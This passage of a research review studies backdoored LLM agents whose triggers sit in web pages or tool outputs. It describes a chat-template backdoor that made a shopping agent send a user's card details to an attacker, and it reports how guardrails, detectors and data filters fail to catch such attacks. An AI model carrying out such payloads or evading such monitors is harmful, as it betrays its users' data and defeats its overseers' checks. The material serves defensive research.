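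A natural trigger doesn't need a hostile page. A date activates *SilentCall*, and the brand name that Yang and colleagues use as a trigger already appears in legitimate search results. The attacker doesn't have to attract visitors, but gives up control over the timing.

### The checkout demonstration

Fogel and colleagues showed in 2026 how an ordinary payment form can set off a hidden instruction in a browsing agent. They ran browser-use, a popular open-source agent framework, on Qwen3-14B and changed only the model's chat template, leaving the framework and the model's weights unmodified. The chat template is a small program inside the model file that puts the conversation into the format the model expects. It runs every time browser-use queries the model.

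With slightly simplified symbols, the altered template T′ works like this:

T′(m) = π ⊕ T(m) if τ ∈ m_last

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Here m is the conversation, m_last is its latest message, T is the original template, τ is the trigger and π is the attacker's instruction. The instruction goes before everything else, including the developer's system prompt. Without the trigger, the model receives the same input as it would with a clean template.

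In the test, the user asked the agent to buy two products from a mock shop and supplied a name, an address and made-up card details. The trigger was two labels that normally appear on card payment forms. As soon as the checkout form appeared, the agent ran a script that sent the user's name, email address, shipping address and full card details to a server the researchers controlled. It then filled in the form, completed the purchase and reported success. This happened in all four runs.

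#### Where the template found the trigger

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* defines the general attack as one where the template searches the latest message labelled as the user's. The description of the shop test mentions only the latest message in the conversation, without giving its label. In either case, the trigger text seems to have come from the page, because the payload followed when the form appeared and not when the agent received the request. This is an observation trigger if we classify triggers by who wrote the text, even if the harness delivered the page in a message labelled as the user's.

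This backdoor, however, is in the template rather than trained into the weights, and it would remain if someone replaced the weights with clean ones. The template is an ordinary program that finds the trigger by comparing strings, so the demonstration avoids the hardest part of a trained attack, getting a model to recognise the trigger reliably during other work. The model only had to obey an instruction in the most privileged part of its input.

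The demonstration also did not require control of a website, since a normal shop would display the same labels. It is good evidence that text on a page can activate a hidden condition and that a real harness will carry out the resulting action, but it provides no evidence that a planted string would attract or activate agents on the open web.

The test was also small, and four successes in four runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 40%. In the three control runs, the agent had to recommend a T-shirt without going to the checkout, and nothing leaked. The template stayed dormant on that task, but these runs differed from the purchase runs in more than the trigger. Fogel and colleagues reasonably didn't run the purchase with a clean template, since a clean template contains no payload. Their much larger experiments, with 3,868 agent runs, put the trigger phrase in the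 user's request, so they don't test triggers in web pages.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Hostile pages aimed at AI agents certainly exist. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has observed them in its own data, including a page designed to get an advert past an AI reviewer. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes similar findings by Google and Forcepoint. Three larger searches give an idea of how common such text is:

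| Search | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses, plus pages from two other search services | 15,387 injected instructions, 13 of them attempts to extract data |
| Nakibly and Babo | 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 43 hidden attacks, 19 of them attempts to steal secrets |
| Andrews | 217 million web responses | 7,959 sites with technical headers aimed at agents, 30 of them with injection attempts |

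The last row comes from *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026). Most of the text found in these searches is unrelated to theft. Many website owners want to stop AI systems from copying their content or to expose automated visitors, and the largest group of texts in Khodayari and colleagues' collection is meant to make models produce rubbish. GitHub projects mostly use hidden text to coordinate their own agents.

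All of this is prompt injection or other text addressed to AI. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no documented real-world case of a trained backdoor that fires on a web page or tool result. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, 2026 and found no public example of the full chain from a dormant implant to widespread destruction. That attack is much more ambitious than leaking one shopper's address, so the lack of a public example doesn't rule out smaller cases.

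#### The closest known case

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five used tampered chat templates, the method that Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated.

In two of the models, the template made every reply begin with a command that unpacks a Windows trojan from the end of the model file, with no trigger in the conversation. The other three gave coding agents instructions to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), they did so whenever the user typed a very common phrase, which makes the phrase a query trigger. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face had disabled all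 five repositories by November 29, but a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another distribution site, where it had 173 downloads.

This case is evidence that people download tampered models and that criminals want to reach agents through them. It is little help in estimating how many models contain trained backdoors, because both campaigns left traces in the template or at the end of the file, and a backdoor in the weights leaves no trace in either place.

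The searches of web pages would probably miss a trigger too. Khodayari and colleagues looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and Nakibly and Babo kept only hidden text that clearly addressed an AI system. Both filters would miss a trigger that reads like an ordinary remark about screen readers.

A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that attackers may not need backdoors yet. Writing an injection takes minutes and requires no poisoned model. But the injections people have published are fairly weak. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked after the researchers removed the HTML comments. If agents keep getting better at ignoring instructions on pages, a trigger that contains no instruction will become more attractive to attackers.

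## Testing and defending agents when the trigger lies in the environment

Older defences against backdoors in language models mostly check the user's input for a trigger or a single answer for something odd. When the trigger is in a web page or a tool's output, checking the user's input won't find it, and checking the agent's behaviour means spotting one bad step in a long run of ordinary ones. *LLM agents security duality*, a June 2026 survey, describes dedicated defences for agents as still scarce.

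### What a test has to include

The user sends the same sneaker request whether or not a product page contains the trigger. Any score that a filter computes from the request is therefore the same in both cases. If the filter flags 5% of requests in clean runs, it will also flag 5% in runs where the backdoor fires later, and no improvement to the filter can change this. (The request can still be a clue if it makes a particular page likely.)

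The same filter would also be difficult to use on web pages. Li and colleagues tested ONION, which looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, on triggers in user requests. It ranked a meaningless two-letter string as the most suspicious word, but ranked ordinary words used as triggers around 21st on average. Web pages are full of product codes and element numbers, so even a meaningless string would be one of many that look suspicious.

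Testers also can't detect an observation trigger from clean benchmark scores, which measure only how the agent behaves without it. Zeng and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3.6-27B with a copy they had edited to react to a string in the agent's context. Both solved 65.8% of problems from a 2026 mathematics competition on the first attempt. On 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and the edited copy 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the agents that Qiu and colleagues backdoored scored higher than their clean counterparts.

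A useful test has to put candidate strings into the text that the agent reads while it works. Boisvert and colleagues did this with DoomArena, a framework that inserts text into an agent's pages during a run, and a defender could do the same. Putting the strings in the prompt instead may miss a trigger that the model learned only in a certain format or position, as one of Zhan and colleagues' agents did. The test also needs the harness and tools the agent will use in practice, varied tasks, and a matching run without the string. Testers should compare every tool call in the two runs, since the final messages may be identical.

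Suppose the tester has the right string and the payload appears in a share s of triggered runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a trigger sets off the backdoor in a fraction s of runs, a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once needs 5 runs when s is 50%, 59 when s is 5%, and 165 when s is 1.8%. Testing 1,000 candidate strings at s = 5% therefore takes 59,000 runs, and a trigger split across several pages multiplies the number of combinations. Khilar's ranking of tokens by the changes that fine-tuning left in the weights might shorten the list of candidates, but it requires the base model and several clean fine-tunes for comparison.

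### Detectors and their false alarms

Yang and colleagues adapted DAN, a detector designed for text classifiers, to their shopping agents. DAN records the numbers the model computes internally, called hidden states, on clean runs, then measures how far the hidden states for a new thought lie from the clean ones. The researchers set the distance threshold so that 5% of clean samples would raise a false alarm.

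At that setting, DAN missed 83% to 96% of the attacks with a trigger in the request and 100% of those with a trigger in an observation, even when the step to inspect was specified. Flagging 5% of thoughts at random would have caught about 5% of the attacks, so DAN did worse than chance on observation triggers at this threshold. Its scores did contain a weak signal, ranking an attacked thought as more unusual than a clean one in 62% to 69% of pairs, but no attacked thought scored high enough to be flagged.

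According to Yang and colleagues, attacks are hard to detect in an agent's thoughts because a thought is long and varied, while the sign of an attack is a short phrase inside it. Their payload is especially hard to detect because a thought about buying a particular shoe is normal for a shopping agent. A thought about sending an address to a stranger might stand out more. Feng and colleagues expect similar difficulties for detectors based on token probabilities, because an agent's run mixes any suspicious signal with retrieved documents and tool outputs.

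#### Guardrails during a run

Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, which inspect each observation and action and stop the task if either looks harmful. With a harmless-looking trigger, the attack still succeeded in 100% of customer-service runs and 94% to 95% of web runs. In the environment-poisoning experiment, where the trigger is an injection, the attack again succeeded in 100% of customer-service runs. It succeeded in 85% of web runs with LlamaFirewall and 93% with Granite Guardian, compared with 92% without a guardrail.

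LlamaFirewall did better in one less prominent test, reducing the attack success rate from 55% to 37% when a small model trained on retail tasks handled airline customers. A larger model in the same test showed no such improvement.

The filters failed partly because they were set to detect only jailbreaks, insecure code, hidden characters and unethical or harmful content. A tool call containing a customer's address fits none of these categories, and customer-service agents make such calls routinely. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the harm usually depends on the user's goal and the earlier steps, so a guardrail can't identify it from a single observation or action.

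#### Screening the training data

Developers can also run guardrails over recorded runs before training on them. Boisvert and colleagues tried four on both kinds of poisoned data. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, followed by the share of clean samples flagged:

| Guardrail | Web, harmless trigger | Web, injection | Customer service, harmless trigger | Customer service, injection |
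|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.9% | 0 / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6% | 69.3 / 0% | 4.3 / 6.3% | 9.7 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% | 0 / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3% | 6.6 / 6.0% | 7.8 / 51.8% | 20.8 / 50.3% |

Only AprielGuard on web data with an injection was clearly useful. It would still have missed about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples, which Boisvert and colleagues consider enough for an attack. Their conclusion is plausible but not certain, because they base it on a separate experiment with a harmless trigger and didn't train a model on the filtered data.

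GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean customer-service data because it reacted to addresses and card numbers. The researchers counted a detection only if the guardrail flagged the correct turn, so a developer who discarded every flagged run would probably remove more than 20.8% of the poisoned data, but would also lose half of the clean data.

#### Looking at the weights

A detector that examines a model's weights has the advantage of working even when the defender doesn't know the trigger or where it will appear. Boisvert and colleagues tested *Watch the Weights*, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to find the main directions in which the weights have changed. It then flags a task if the model's internal activity along those directions falls outside the range for known clean tasks.

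The method flagged 100% of attacked tasks, but it also flagged 97% of clean customer-service tasks and 100% of clean web tasks, so it did little better than flagging everything. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the examples used to define the normal range. In customer service, most of these examples were general tool calls, so ordinary airline conversations fell outside that range. Better examples might help, but a developer would need a good sample of the agent's future tasks in advance.

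Zeng and colleagues had more success detecting backdoors planted with Lazarus, their method of editing a few neurons so that the model responds to triggers in user requests or tool outputs. Their detector looks for unusual patterns in the last layer's weights and needs no clean reference model. It caught 91.4% of edited models (32 of 35) and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones (3 of 31). With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

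All the edited models came from the same attack, and the detector may miss a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning has spread across the whole model. False alarms would also be a problem on a large download site. If one model in 1,000 contained such an edit, fewer than one in 100 alarms would be real.

### Comparing the agent's actions with the request

*ReAgent*, Li and colleagues' defence, looks for inconsistencies in the agent's behaviour rather than for the trigger. It uses the agent's own model as the judge. At each step, the model checks whether the action matches the preceding thought. After the task, it reconstructs the user's instruction from the recorded thoughts and compares the result with the real instruction.

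The two checks put the attacker in a bind. If the payload appears only in the action, it contradicts the thought. If the thought mentions it as well, the reconstructed instruction is likely to include something the user never requested. In the table, each range covers three models and both types of payload:

| Task | Attacks that still succeeded | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24–47% | 3–6% |
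| Database | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Web shopping | 10–48% | 12–24% |

These results are much better than those from rewording the user's request, which left attack success rates of 46% to 99%. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, an agent handling 50,000 runs a month would set off about 2,500 false alarms. The hardest task was shopping, where the payload favoured one brand of sneakers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a purchase is difficult to spot when it fits the request but favours the attacker.

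Every trigger in these experiments was in the user's instruction, so there are no results for triggers in the environment. The checks don't depend on where the trigger is, so they might well work there too. But false alarms could become more common, because pages also give an agent legitimate reasons to do things the user never mentioned, such as looking for another seller when a shoe is out of stock.

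The timing of the second check is a bigger weakness, because it takes place after the task, when an address may already be on the attacker's server. The judge is also the suspected model, and it reads its own earlier thoughts, so any trigger quoted in them reaches the judge too. Using a separate model from a trusted source as the judge would avoid this.

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, includes a judge that might suit observation triggers better. Before a tool call runs, the judge receives the user's task, the proposed call and a general policy, but not the retrieved content. A trigger on a page can therefore reach the judge only if the agent copies it into the call. The benchmark tests prompt injections, so the judge's effect on trained backdoors is unknown.

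### Whether further training removes the backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues trained already backdoored agents further on clean data. The customer-service agent's attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on up to 5,000 samples, mostly general examples of tool use. The web agent's rate stayed at 100% after training on its original data with all the poison removed. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion left the attack success rate of their customer-service backdoor at 99.6%.

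Li and colleagues had a similar result with a trigger in the request: 93% of attacks still worked after training on 3,000 ordinary chat examples. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, however, clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect. A developer therefore can't be sure whether a backdoor has survived clean training.

#### Replacing one backdoor with another

In August 2026, Huang and colleagues published a study of a stranger approach. The defender doesn't know the original backdoor, so they plant a second one with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger. They hope that this will also remove the first backdoor. After planting the second backdoor, but before removing it, the researchers found the following in 100 runs:

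| Outcome for the original backdoor | Runs | Reaction to the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The old payload almost never appeared, and the model usually no longer acknowledged the trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model still acknowledged the trigger but almost never carried out the old payload |
| Partly survived | 10 | The old payload appeared in some cases |
| Persisted | 15 | The old payload appeared at least half the time |

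In another 15 runs, the model didn't learn the second backdoor. The old trigger activated the new payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 cases described as "rerouted". In most of the other 11, the model detected the trigger but usually took neither harmful action.

The best predictor was whether the two triggers were of the same type, such as two locations or two languages. When they were, the original backdoor never persisted. Huang and colleagues had trained the model to acknowledge all triggers of one type with the same phrase. They suggest that the second backdoor replaces the action that follows this phrase, so the old trigger either leads to the new action or stops working. Among the rerouted cases, the new payload replaced the old one in 6 of 10 with matching types and 2 of 9 with different types.

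Whether a backdoor survives also seems to depend on which model wrote the poisoned runs. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived well and rebuilt them with runs from a different teacher model. The new versions worked just as reliably at first, but four of the five disappeared after the second backdoor was added. Something in the style of the recorded runs may therefore make a backdoor durable, but five cases are too few to identify it.

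Planting several backdoors together made them harder to remove, and only 36% were erased. The type of payload and the fine-tuning method didn't reliably predict the outcome. It is unclear how much of the erasure comes from the second backdoor and how much from extra training of any kind. A control with the same amount of clean training would separate the two effects.

The second half of the procedure improved the results considerably. When Huang and colleagues trained the model to continue the user's task despite the new trigger, the rate of the original payload fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18. These samples contained a disproportionate number of backdoors that hadn't persisted through the first half, so the results somewhat overstate the procedure's success. A defender who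 stops halfway would have an agent with a new backdoor and perhaps the old one as well.

These experiments all used the same 8-billion-parameter model and put the triggers in the system prompt or in the language or style of the request. If matching the trigger type matters as much as it seems to, a defender worried about triggers in web pages should probably put the practice trigger in tool outputs, though nobody has tested this yet.

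### Ignoring instructions or never seeing the page

Many defences against prompt injection try to make a model ignore instructions in the data it reads. *NetInjectBench* includes prompts that tell the model to distrust retrieved content, and StruQ and SecAlign train models to behave similarly. Filters also target injected instructions, and the one in *LivePI* (2026) searches for phrases such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or reveal secrets.

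None of these defenses protects against a backdoored model that has learned to treat a remark about screen readers as a trigger. The remark contains no instruction for the model to refuse or the filter to detect. Even when the page did contain an instruction inside Chen and colleagues' secret marker, models with SecAlign almost always obeyed it.

Other defences keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, so they can stop an observation trigger whatever its wording. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it divides the work. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan before the system opens any pages. A quarantined model reads the pages but has no tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security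 rules before each tool call.

In the sneaker purchase, the plan might be to search, have the quarantined model pick a suitable shoe from the results, and buy it. If the trigger is on the results page, the planner never reads it. In terms of the earlier definition, t is not in the planner's input, so even a backdoored planner follows its normal policy. The quarantined model does read the trigger, but it can only return an answer:

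| Payload | Ordinary agent | Agent with a separate planner |
|---|---|---|
| Send the user's address to a stranger | Possible | Blocked if the plan has no such step |
| Download and run a script | Possible | Blocked if the plan has no such step |
| Buy the attacker's favourite brand | Possible | Still possible if the quarantined model picks the shoe |
| Give the user false information from a page | Possible | Still possible |

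*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) makes the same distinction for injections, which can't add a tool call to a fixed plan but can make an answer wrong. A wrong answer can still leak data if the plan sends it somewhere. In one example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then emails. Labeling the notes as private can stop this, but labels on the data alone aren't always enough. If the plan branches on the answer, an observer can learn something about the notes from which branch runs.

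#### Allowing the planner to react

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, proposed a more flexible design called Fides. The planner chooses one action at a time, and the harness replaces untrusted tool results with variable names. If the planner has to read the text behind a variable, the harness marks the planner's whole context as untrusted and can block consequential actions, such as sending an email to an outsider. A backdoored planner that reads the trigger may still attempt the payload, but the harness blocks it because the text came from an untrusted source, regardless of what the text says.

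This protection depends on correct labels. A shop might treat its customer database as trusted, although customers wrote some of the entries. The trigger in Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service attack was in such a record. Costa and colleagues also assume that the model is trustworthy, so their security results don't directly cover a backdoored planner. A trigger in the user's request would still reach the planner.

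#### What the separation costs

For agents with a limited set of well-defined tools, any loss in task completion is modest. Without its policy checks, Fides completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic planner. With GPT-4o and policies enforced on both, Fides completed 8% more tasks, presumably because the policies block the basic planner more often. The policies are essential because, without them, some injections got through every planner, including Fides.

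Agents that operate a whole computer are a harder case because the right click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a plan with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie banner. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in a simpler benchmark with fixed tools.

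Their main result is that the isolated agents kept up to 57% of the performance of ordinary ones, given five attempts at each of 109 tasks that an ordinary Claude agent had apparently been able to solve. With a single attempt, they kept 28%. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, while a version based on Fides used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step.

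Foerster and colleagues also found a remaining weakness, which they call branch steering. A fake cookie banner in an advert caused the model that reads the screen to make an error, so the program followed an existing branch of the plan to the attacker's site. If that model had a backdoor, a trigger could presumably do the same without a convincing banner. Taking both models from the same untrusted source would therefore be unwise.

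Newer designs may lose less performance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) paired a GPT-5 planner with each of two smaller screen-reading models and compared each pair with that screen-reading model alone. Task completion rose by 8.6 percentage points with the smaller screen-reading model and 2.5 with the larger, although the pair with the larger model did worse in three applications, including Chrome. Part of the gain surely comes from adding a much stronger planner.

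Some designs preserve more of the agent's usefulness by relaxing the separation. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that IPIGuard, which is more permissive than CaMeL, completed 74% of ordinary tasks with one Gemini model, compared with 58% without a defence. Some injections still succeeded. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which the agent never receives the results of its actions. An observation trigger can't affect this agent, but the agent also can't do tasks that depend on what it finds, such as comparing sneakers.

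Not every defence called "CaMeL-style" keeps this separation. The version in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, checks commands against rules derived from the user's request but leaves out the quarantined model. A trigger would therefore still reach the model that chooses actions, and only the rules could stop the payload. This version hardly changed the success rate of injections.

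### Limiting the damage

Permission limits can make a backdoor's payload fail, though they don't stop the backdoor from firing. An agent without access to saved card details can't leak them, and one that can contact only approved servers can't send an address directly to the attacker. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could then choose another payload, such as deleting data, changing permissions or emailing information through an approved service.

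Tight limits on permissions can also stop an agent from doing its job. In *INFUSE*, a policy that gave agents only the permissions they seemed to need reduced their useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models tested. The benchmark used a simplified version of the policy for command-line tasks, so a carefully adjusted version might reduce useful work less.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that users approve commands, file changes and outgoing data before the agent acts, and that they keep a log of its actions. Approval works best when the request shows exactly what the agent will do. A user who sees that their home address is about to go to an unfamiliar server has a good chance of stopping the leak. Approval is less useful against a backdoor that makes the agent choose sneakers from a particular well-known brand, because the user has no reason to object to the choice.

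People who have to approve every click an agent makes soon stop reading the requests, a problem Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. It therefore makes sense to require approval only for payments, deletions and sending data to someone new.
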